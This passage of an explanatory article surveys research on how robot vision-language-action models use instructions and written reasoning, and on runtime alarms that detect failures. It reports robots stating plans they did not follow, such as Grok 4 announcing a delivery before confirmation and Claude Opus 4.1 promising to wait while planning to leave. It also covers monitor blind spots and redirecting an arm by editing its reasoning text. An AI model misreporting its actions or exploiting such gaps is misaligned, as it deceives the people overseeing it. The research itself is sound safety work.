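| Object | 91.0% → 31.6% | 100% → 96.0% | 100% → 60.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% | 89.2% → 0.0% |
| Spatial | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | – | – |
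| Goal | 92.6% → 5.8% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | – |
| Long | 86.4% → 56.6% | – | 87.6% → 28.0% | 83.0% → 67.0% | – |

On the Goal suite, no model did much better than the 10% limit for a policy that ignores language, including OpenVLA-OFT, which had seemed to exceed that limit in Fei and colleagues' test. The two groups may have used differently trained versions.

Grant and colleagues take the table as evidence that language matters only when the scene leaves the task open. This fits the OpenVLA-OFT results, but SmolVLA failed in all 500 rollouts on the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction. A version of SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, kept 82% success on easy tasks without an instruction. An empty instruction is also a distribution shift, so a policy that never received one in training may fail because the input is unfamiliar,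 even if it would not have needed the information in the words.

Two other tests changed the wording of the instruction. π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 rollouts when told not to do it. When the researchers replaced the object's name but left the scene alone, the final position of π0.5's hand did not change significantly. They infer that π0.5 needs some object name to start moving but doesn't use the name to decide where to go. That conclusion is too strong for the Goal suite, where the tasks share a single scene and the correct instruction raises success from 5.8% to 92.6%. There, π0.5 must be using the words to choose its destination, though perhaps it relies on the instruction as a whole rather than the object's name.

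### What a linear probe can find

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read some fact from a model's activations:

y = w · h + b

The vector h contains the activations, y is the probe's estimate, and researchers fit the numbers w and b to examples where they know the right answer. Fitting them doesn't change the VLA. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily accessible form.

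Probes on the late layers of every VLA in the study identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The types included correct, empty and negated instructions, and ones that named the wrong object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction but mostly don't use it when the scene shows the goal. They also write that the probes find "grounding intact", which would mean that the models still connect words with the things they refer to. Identifying the type of instruction doesn't establish that, because a probe could recognise a negated instruction by the word "don't" even if the model connected no word with any object on the table.

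In the negation test, the activations distinguished "do not" from the plain instruction, but π0.5 carried out the task anyway. Information from the input can remain in a network's activations even if the policy doesn't use it. To test whether the policy uses it, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the arm does. Grant and colleagues did this using probes that predicted actions. When they removed the probes' directions w from the activations, the rollouts failed, which suggests that the policy needs something in those directions. But many kinds of damage to the activations can make the arm fail, so a failure is less informative than a specific change in behaviour.

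Probes of GR00T's activations also predicted whether a rollout would succeed, with 96.4% accuracy. Alarms that monitor a robot's activations depend on this kind of prediction, and they can work even if the signal they detect has no effect on the arm.

### Sparse autoencoders and the lost 5%

A probe finds only what researchers ask it to predict. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits the activations into a long list of features, without anyone naming them beforehand. The version in this study computes

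z = TopK(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Wᵀz + b

W turns the activations h into a list four or eight times as long, and TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from those 64 entries. Training adjusts W and b so that the result, ĥ, is as close to h as possible. Because only a few entries, called features, are active at a time, researchers hope that each will correspond to something they can recognise, such as a wine bottle or the movement of opening a drawer.

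The usual measure of a good reconstruction is the share of variance it keeps:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on the activations for each of π0.5's 50 upcoming actions separately, and others on the average over all 50. The second kind had an R² above 0.95. But when the researchers put its reconstruction back into the running policy, in place of the real activations, average success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

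The averaging removes the differences between the 50 actions. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 while the gripper should stay open and −1 once it should close, which is after 30 of the 50 actions. The average is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. With 0.2 in all 50 places, the gripper gets a constant weak signal to stay open and never closes. If this number varies little compared with the others, averaging it barely lowers R², because the formula weights each number by how much it varies, not by its effect on the arm. The autoencoder was also trained to reproduce the average, so a score against that target would not count what the averaging had already removed.

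| Model | No autoencoder | Each action separately | Average over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging ruined the performance of two models, barely affected two others and improved X-VLA's. The original OpenVLA failed in every rollout even with the separate version, unless the autoencoder was at the last layer. It selects each action from 256 fixed steps, so a small reconstruction error can make it select the wrong one. A reconstruction therefore needs testing in the running robot before anyone draws conclusions from its features.

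The features are also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues matched them to 79 concepts by finding features that were more active in tasks involving a given object or movement. Switching off a single matched feature had no effect on success in 28% of cases for SmolVLA and up to 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers suggest that several features share each concept, so the others make up for the missing one. Alternatively, the feature might accompany the concept without contributing to the action. The same problem occurs in language models. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), many AI agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features could reliably steer what the model wrote.

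### Turning up the neurons for "slow"

*Steering* means changing activations during a run to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs without training an autoencoder, by treating single neurons as if they stood for words. Part of each layer, the feed-forward part, computes

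FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. A VLA inherits a vocabulary from the language model it grew out of, and each wᵢ raises the probability of some words in it more than others. For one neuron in π0-FAST, a version of π0, the top words included "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer". A neuron in the last layer favoured Spanish given names, which a robot arm presumably has little use for. In a sample from π0, such patterns were about as common as in the language model before robot training.

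Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons whose top words concerned speed and clamped them, holding fᵢ at a fixed value whatever the input. They tried this with OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks in simulation. On average, the hand moved 28% further with the "fast" neurons clamped than with the "slow" ones. The effect varied widely between settings, from a very large difference to a tiny one in the opposite direction.

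The team trained π0-FAST to put a toy penguin in a basket with a real UR5 arm. In the 75 demonstrations, the penguin was lifted to a low, medium or high level, but the instruction was always the same, so nothing in training linked the word "low" to a low path. Clamping six "low" neurons nevertheless gave the lowest paths of any condition, while clamping six "high" ones made little difference. In a second task, with a toy seal, clamping "slow" neurons shortened the steps the model computed for the arm, while clamping "fast" ones changed little. The team computed steered and unsteered actions side by side, but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. This kept the comparison fair, because every version received the same images, but it leaves open how the arm would have moved if the steering had affected the images the model received next.

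The team compared the steering with two alternatives. Clamping six randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the choice of neurons mattered. Adding words like "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the steering. The experiment used ten rollouts per condition and a single random group, so the results only suggest that "low" and "slow" neurons from language training can affect a robot's movements. There is little evidence of this for the opposite words, which barely worked.

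### Pushing towards failure to get success

Speed and height are easy to measure, but a designer usually cares more about whether the robot does the task. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, used steering to improve π0.5's success in changed scenes, with its weights left as they were. For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts and trained linear classifiers, which work like probes, to recognise activations from failures. They then added a multiple of the classifier's own weights w to the activations r:

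r′ = r ± α (‖r‖ / ‖w‖) w

The fraction scales the push to the size of the activations, and α sets the push's strength, which ranges from 3% to 20%. The researchers chose α by trying five values for each task.

On 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO with moved objects or new backgrounds, the method raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%. Using a random direction instead of w gave 44.0%, so the improvement depended on w. With the method, a real arm removed a memory module from a motherboard in 22 of 50 rollouts, up from 12, and pulled out a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6.

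The ± in the formula means that w can be added or subtracted. Lei and colleagues added it in 6 of the 15 tasks, and success rose in five of them, even though w points towards activations that the classifier associates with failure, so adding it should hurt. In one of the five, the robot had to put alphabet soup in a basket after the objects had changed places, and often took the butter instead. Adding w raised its success from 39.3% to 90.0%. Lei and colleagues also added w in both tasks on the real arm.

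The classifiers were good at recognising failures, so the activations contained information about them. But, as Lei and colleagues warn, the direction that best predicts failure need not cause it. They suggest that w may represent some property that a task can have too much or too little of. The directions were also specific to particular failures. One direction helped with the soup after the objects had moved, but it lowered success when the background had changed instead, perhaps because the robot then tended to confuse the soup with salad dressing rather than butter. Steering can repair a known failure without anyone knowing what the failure consists of, but it needs new rollouts for each one.

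### Edits that leave the scene in play

A better test of what activations do makes a small change early in the network and lets the later layers process the current scene. Grant and colleagues ran such a test, which avoids most of the problems with the 99.6% result. They replaced the instruction with filler words such as "the" and "of", then edited one early layer of the vision-language model to restore what the true instruction would have added. The arm had to complete the chosen task in a scene that allowed several.

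With the filler alone, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts on the Goal suite. Adding a single direction at layer 2 raised this to 113, not far below the 139 with the true instruction. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and the direction for a different task gave 2. The arm had to finish the task, so moving roughly the right way was not enough, and the camera images still affected its movements. This is good evidence that early activations in the vision-language model select the goal. But the edit came from rollouts in the same scene and had no competing instruction to overcome, so the test doesn't show that it would work under other conditions.

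The results again differed between models. In SmolVLA, the single direction never worked, but copying the activations for each word of the true instruction gave 44 successes in 50. GR00T N1.5 completed the chosen task in 93 of 100 rollouts when the edit was different for each word position. Grant and colleagues found no edit that restored the goal in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and words in one network. The best edit succeeded in 8 of 30 rollouts, compared with 6 of 30 for a random direction.

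In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's Long suite and measured how this changed the actions predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They then restored the original activations in the action expert one layer at a time to see how much each layer contributed. Both models' predictions changed little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, which fits Grant and colleagues' test with replaced names. The predictions changed a lot when the instruction was empty, and even more when a direction was reversed, such as "right" instead of "left".

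In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. As with the averaged autoencoder, a small part of the activations had a disproportionately large effect. Language had its strongest effect in the early layers where GR00T's expert receives input from the vision-language model. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that a word affected the action, but not that the model had interpreted it correctly.

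An inspector using these methods on another robot would have to search again for the layers that work. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues tried and failed to restore the goal at layers 9 and 13 of the vision-language model before finding that layers 2 and 5 worked.

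## Robots that state a plan and do something else

Some robots produce a written plan, or reasons in plain language, before they move. They learn to produce this text in training, just as they learn to move, and in some robots the text and the movement are only weakly related. This limits how far an inspector can rely on reading the text and stopping the robot if the plan is wrong. That check seems simpler than studying the model's activations, which takes a copy of the model and a lot of trial and error.

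### One network, or a planner and a controller

In a *unified* design, one network produces text and then actions. DeepThinkVLA, a VLA with 2.9 billion parameters, takes in camera images and an instruction and writes a few sentences about where things are and what to do next. The same network takes these sentences as further input and outputs ten short actions, then produces new text from new images.

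In a *planner–controller* design, a language model chooses the steps and a separate program or VLA carries them out. An early case was Google's SayCan from 2022, whose language model could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag (Understanding Robots, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a more recent system from Google DeepMind. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) says that in this kind of system the language model handles planning and social behaviour, while the VLA outputs values such as gripper positions and joint angles. Figure's Helix 02 also has a planning layer, but it passes numbers to the next layer instead of sentences, so there is no plan to read.

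HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, does not use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra calls one of five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies where to apply it. A laptop then computes the arm's path.

HomeBody's choice of skill affects the movement, because choosing "open the drawer" starts the drawer program. A VLA's movements, however, can be unaffected by the step it receives, as the LIBERO tests showed. In either design, the stated reasons may not be what led to the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose a robot writes "The cup is fragile, so I will move slowly" and then moves slowly. If every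 demonstration with a cup was slow, the arm might have moved slowly without the sentence, in which case the sentence would not explain the movement.

### Comparing a plan with its predicted outcome

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, measured whether a robot achieves what its plan describes. They had Gemini divide videos of LIBERO demonstrations into steps and write a sentence for each, and checked the results by hand. They then trained a version of π0 to produce the full plan, the steps already done and the next step, followed by the actions. Training minimised

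L = 0.5 × L(text) + 0.5 × L(action)

where the two parts are the errors in reproducing the written plan and the demonstrated movement. Nothing in the formula compares the plan with what the arm achieves. On ten familiar long tasks, the plans were always correct and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the plan called for the soup and the arm took the cream cheese.

SEAL checks for mismatches between the stated plan and the robot's actions before the arm moves. For each step of the plan, it draws ten candidate action sequences from the model and runs each in its own copy of the simulator until the model would produce new text. GPT-4o then receives the first image of the episode, the last image of the candidate's run and the plan's sentence for that step. It returns 1 if the step looks complete and 0 if not. The robot carries out the first candidate that gets a 1.

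With SEAL, the policy succeeded in 94% to 97% of rollouts on the familiar tasks, and in over 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions. With a new viewpoint and background it succeeded in only 45%, though this was over 17 points better than the next best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, using ten candidates instead of one improved performance by 15%.

If each candidate completed the step with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K candidates did so would be

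1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If each of K = 10 candidates had an independent q = 0.25 chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The 45% success rate with a new viewpoint suggests that the candidates often fail together, so drawing more would not help much. GPT-4o's mistakes may also contribute. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and say that GPT-4o has particular trouble with fine contact between gripper and object and with hidden objects. A real robot would also have to predict the outcomes with a learned model of its surroundings, which will be less accurate than a copy of the simulator.

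SEAL makes the outcome more likely to match the plan. It doesn't show that the plan led to the movement, because the network could derive both from the same camera image.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the text affects the movement by changing the text and leaving the scene unchanged. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the task can't be inferred from the scene. They replaced object names, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The table shows success at the original task in 600 episodes per condition.

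| | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the researchers gave the model a wrong instruction together with the reasoning it produces for the right one, it succeeded 59.3% of the time. That was 47.8 points higher than with wrong reasoning, and success rose on all ten tasks. Nothing else in the input named the right goal, so the reasoning must have affected what the arm did. But it did not fully make up for the wrong instruction. Success was 38 points below the unedited runs, while the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

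In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and found almost no effect on its success rate. They kept the instruction correct and ran 100 simulated episodes per condition. The model succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded in 91% when they reversed the stated actions, for instance from "grasp" to "release". Chance could explain all these differences. The edits changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of cases, but not in the direction the text described.

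Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the movement of the robot's fingers. When the unedited reasoning mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved to match 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because a plan to grasp a bowl can be correct well before the fingers close. The opposite movements are less likely to be harmless. When the text mentioned releasing, the fingers closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time.

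The two studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. In an earlier run, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on the Goal suite, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three, where the scene reveals more about the task. The average loss across the four suites would be about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues measured a gain of 1 point after changing object names, with a margin of error that allows a loss of up to 5. The mix of tasks therefore probably explains most of the disagreement, but not all.

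They also edited different kinds of statement. Karnik and colleagues note that in experiments by Trinh's team, DeepThinkVLA's actions depended on object names but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. Similarly, π0 still followed instructions when researchers shuffled the words.

Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA did follow the reasoning it was given, even though the instruction was for a different task. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction.

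Karnik and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning while the robot was running. Their method, TRUST, uses a second network to predict from the images and the unfinished text how likely the completed reasoning is to be correct. If the reasoning will probably be wrong, TRUST favours words that raise its predicted chance of being correct. They applied it to DeepThinkVLA and to Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives a simulated car, and had Claude Opus 5 judge which reasoning was correct.

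| Model | Correct reasoning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 75.9% → 90.0% | Collisions in difficult scenes: 15.3% → 10.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 68.8% → 85.9% (choice of action) | Success: 78.9% → 78.3% |

In one scene, Alpamayo's reasoning mentioned a green light for traffic going straight on, although the car was about to turn left and faced a yellow arrow. With corrected reasoning, the planned path had the car slowing towards a stop. DeepThinkVLA's success rate didn't improve, even though its reasoning improved more than Alpamayo's. Of 1,509 episodes, 68 changed from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

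Driving models can also describe one manoeuvre and follow a different path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed an object from the camera images. The written reasoning and the path could both change in response, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text.

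### Passing the butter

In Butter-Bench, the company Andon Labs tested planners without the complication of an arm. A language model controls a small wheeled robot with a tray by choosing commands such as drive, rotate, take a photo, send a message or dock. Five of the six tasks are parts of a request to pass the butter. The robot has to find packages, work out which one contains butter, notice that the person who asked has left their desk, wait until someone confirms taking the butter, and reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres. The sixth task is to complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes.

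Each model tried each task five times. Three people also used a web page to steer the robot, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| In control | Find packages | Notice absence | Wait for pickup | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
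| Grok 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 67% | 95% |

Each model had only 30 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12, one more than Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini ER 1.5, the planner from Gemini Robotics 1.5, had further training for robots but succeeded in 8. The difference between the two Gemini models could be chance, but the results don't suggest that the extra training helped.

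In some runs, what the robot did did not match the model's text. Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and six seconds later ordered the robot to dock, before anyone had replied. In its one successful run on the waiting task, Claude Opus 4.1 sent a message saying the robot would leave once the recipient had taken the butter, but in its reasoning it planned to wait "a brief moment" and then go. The scoring rule accepted a promise to wait, so a run could pass because of the message alone. Outside the scored tasks, a model that was trying to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to photograph the stairs and drove it off the edge.

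### The robot that could not dock

Butter-Bench became known mainly for an incident in early development, before the scored runs. The robot's battery was running out and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, was controlling the robot and kept receiving the same request to redock. At first it listed the battery level and recommended that someone check the robot's position. After about twenty attempts, it wrote that the "system has achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Later replies included therapy notes about "docking anxiety" and a musical to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

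Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* describes a "nervous breakdown" as the robot's "last moments" approached. Yet in the excerpts that Sharrock and colleagues published, the battery is at 19% in both the sober replies and the theatrical ones, and the only visible change is the number of failed attempts.

Such text doesn't require a rule for distress. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is

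P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's earlier replies. Training first fits these probabilities to a vast amount of human writing, and later training adjusts them. In human writing, a twentieth identical error message is more likely to appear in a joke about computers or a story about a robot going mad than in a manual. The replies quoted "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A joke in one reply makes another joke more likely in the next, so the text can escalate without any change in the battery.

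This explanation fits the excerpts, but nobody has tested it on this incident. One test would give the model the same series of failures with a jammed printer instead of an empty battery. If the model's response were still dramatic, the threat to the robot's power supply could not be the main cause.

Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt, but its replies were far less dramatic than the earlier monologue. Since later training can change how a model responds to failure, a calm reply is no better evidence about the model's internal states than a dramatic one.

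It is not known whether Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a state that worked like distress. The network must have represented the repeated failures in some form, since its replies mention them. As with Emo's smile, better evidence would have to come from the activations, for example by finding some that tracked a threat to the robot regardless of how it was described. Even that finding would not settle whether the model felt anything.

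### Reasoning models that operate the arm

Researchers have mostly given later models different tests, so the scores can't be compared with Butter-Bench's 40%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once even though the researchers had told them it was fragile.

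Some general-purpose models now also choose the gripper's positions directly. According to *Understanding Robots*, GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, but has to pause for seconds before each movement.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do the same. In each round it receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn. A conventional program converts this into joint angles. The team used no demonstrations. The model attempted each simulated task several times from the same starting state and received a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training signal for an attempt was

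A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of eight attempts succeed, A is about 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. Training makes all the reasoning and commands the model generated in a successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so the team began with tasks on which it occasionally succeeded.

Training raised success on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares this result with other teams' figures for π0.5. The changed tasks and positions come from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark.

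| Test | Trained Qwen model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |

π0.5 remained better when researchers only reworded the instruction or changed how the objects looked. On a real robot with two arms that was not part of the training, the Qwen model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials after further simulated practice. Before any robot training, it succeeded in none.

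At its highest reasoning setting, the model generates about 3,230 tokens before each movement, which takes 4.3 seconds on an NVIDIA GB300 data-centre processor. At the speed Tang and colleagues report for a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it would take about 15 seconds. These speeds rely on a compressed version of the model that is less accurate than the one tested. The successful trials on the real robot needed 7 to 24 rounds of reasoning and movement. Cutting the reasoning to about 860 tokens per round reduced success on LIBERO to 21.9%.

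This drop suggests that the Qwen model depends on its reasoning far more than DeepThinkVLA does. It doesn't show that the text accurately describes how the model chose a movement. The reward depends only on whether the task succeeded, so training also reinforces a false statement if it comes before a successful movement.

### How far the text helps an inspector

Written reasoning can make a robot easier to correct. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting a robot's reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. They also cite an argument that if a model can't do a task without written reasoning, the necessary calculation has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. The Qwen model may need written reasoning on some tasks, but DeepThinkVLA didn't need it in Karnik and colleagues' test, where it did just as well without it.

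Editing a robot's written reasoning can correct its actions, but it can also misdirect them. Someone with access to the software between the reasoning and the actions could send DeepThinkVLA's arm to a different object by changing a noun in that text. Trinh and colleagues point out that a filter on the user's instructions would not detect this.

Builders therefore need to test which statements a particular model's movements depend on. When the scene alone doesn't determine the goal, DeepThinkVLA's reasoning predicts fairly well which object the arm will reach for. It predicts poorly whether the gripper is about to open or close, and making the statements more accurate did not fix this.

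A monitor that checks whether the reasoning is true, as TRUST does, will miss a correct plan followed by the wrong movement. SEAL can catch that failure if its prediction of the outcome is good enough, but it will approve a bad plan that the robot carries out well. Using both would catch more failures but would slow the robot. With TRUST alone, Alpamayo took about 81% longer to produce each output.

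## Finding failures in operation: alarms on robot arms and Waymo's school-bus recall

A monitor that checks a robot's written plan or simulates its next steps may be too slow for a moving robot. A faster kind of alarm uses numbers that the policy already computes to estimate whether the current run is going wrong. Researchers have built several such alarms for robot arms, with moderate success. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, a failure that the company's tests before release hadn't prevented. Much of the public evidence came from cameras on the buses.

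### An alarm that uses the policy's activations

*SAFE* (2025) presents a small network that runs beside a VLA. At each step, it receives activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into a movement, and outputs a failure score. In the simpler of two versions, the score is

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where eₜ stands for the activations at step t, g is the small network, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

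The researchers trained the detector on successful and failed rollouts. Training raises its score at every step of a failed rollout and lowers it at every step of a successful one. Each rollout has a single label, so nobody had to mark when it went wrong. But the steps before anything went wrong in a failed rollout also count as failure. The detector may learn early signs of trouble from them, or it may just learn which scenes are hard.

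A VLA can attempt tasks that nobody prepared for, so the researchers wanted a detector that would also work on new tasks. They trained the detector on seven tasks from LIBERO's Long suite and tested it on the other three. They also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a physical Franka arm, and again held back three tasks for testing.

Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On unseen tasks in simulation, the simpler version averaged 78.0%. The best competing method, which compares the current activations with stored ones from past successes and failures, averaged 73.9%. Most of the useful information was therefore accessible without training a detector.

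The 78% means that in about one pair out of five, the successful run looked more like a failure than the failed one did. It is not a detection rate, which would depend on where someone sets the threshold. The peak also covers the whole rollout, including the time after the arm's mistake, so a high value doesn't show that the alarm would have come in time.

The researchers recorded when the first alarm came, as a fraction of the rollout, and counted a missed failure as 1. They compared the average with when people judged that the robot had failed or needed help, and concluded that SAFE can raise the alarm early, "potentially before the failure happens". Their individual examples are less impressive. On the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. In one simulated run, OpenVLA missed its grasp and carried on to the placing movement before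 the alarm went off. A warning at that point can stop the robot from wasting time or doing further damage, but it would be too late to keep the robot from dropping a glass.

### An alarm for changes of plan

Agia, Sinha and colleagues, who later developed CUPID, described a detector called STAC in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). STAC, part of their Sentinel system, measures how consistent a policy's successive predictions are. If a policy predicts its next 50 actions and carries out the first five before predicting again, the old and new predictions overlap for 45 actions. STAC samples a batch of possible action sequences at each prediction and calculates the statistical distance between the two batches over the overlap. The researchers hypothesised that large distances go with later failure. Calculating the score requires no training and no examples of failure.

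The SAFE paper also tested STAC and a variant that uses only one sample at each moment. The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, simpler version | STAC, ten samples | STAC, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5% | – | – |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.3% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 62.2% | 70.4% |

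STAC doesn't apply to OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time. It beat SAFE on π0-FAST but did slightly worse than guessing on π0, so an inconsistent plan is a useful warning only for some policies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to STAC because it used ten samples, while STAC's developers used 256. But even ten samples made π0 take 1.52 times as long to produce its actions and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

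STAC will also miss failures in which the robot's plan stays consistent, such as when an arm goes straight to the wrong drawer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore divides failures into two categories and uses a separate detector for each. STAC detects erratic movement, and a vision-language model checks whether the task is progressing. Vision-language models used to judge reward mistook hidden objects for lifted ones, and the second detector may have the same weakness.

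*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a third method, FIPER, which predicts failure only when several observations in a row are unfamiliar and the policy's predicted actions are widely scattered, a sign of uncertainty. Requiring both conditions makes sense for robots that often cope with new scenes, and the method needs no recorded failures. The researchers had tried it only on policies trained for a single task.

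### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold above which the robot stops or calls for a person. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using successful runs alone. The simplest version starts with n successful runs and notes the highest score that each one reached. The builders choose α, the share of successful runs in which they would accept a false alarm. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank

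k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 39 and α = 0.1, this is 40 × 0.9 = 36, so the threshold is the 36th score from the bottom.

To see why this works, imagine that the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions. Nothing sets this run apart from the other 39 in advance, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 37th, 38th, 39th or 40th, which has a probability of 4/40, or 10%. In general,

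P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The formula uses n + 1 because the new run is ranked with the other n. With α = 0.1, the builders need at least nine runs, because with eight, k would be 9 and there would be no ninth score. The 10% is an average over the samples of 39 runs that the builders might have collected. For the sample they have, the true rate will typically be about five percentage points higher or lower.

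SAFE uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run:

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at step t and hₜ is a margin. The simpler detector's score can only rise, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch an early failure would also trigger false alarms in many long, successful runs. With the moving threshold, a new successful run should stay below it from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

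The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because it is calculated only from successful runs. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it equally well and miss about 90% of failures. The guarantee also does not mean that most alarms are real. If an arm succeeds in 95 runs out of 100, a 10% false-alarm rate produces 9.5 false alarms on average. Even if the detector caught all five failures, about two alarms in three would be false.

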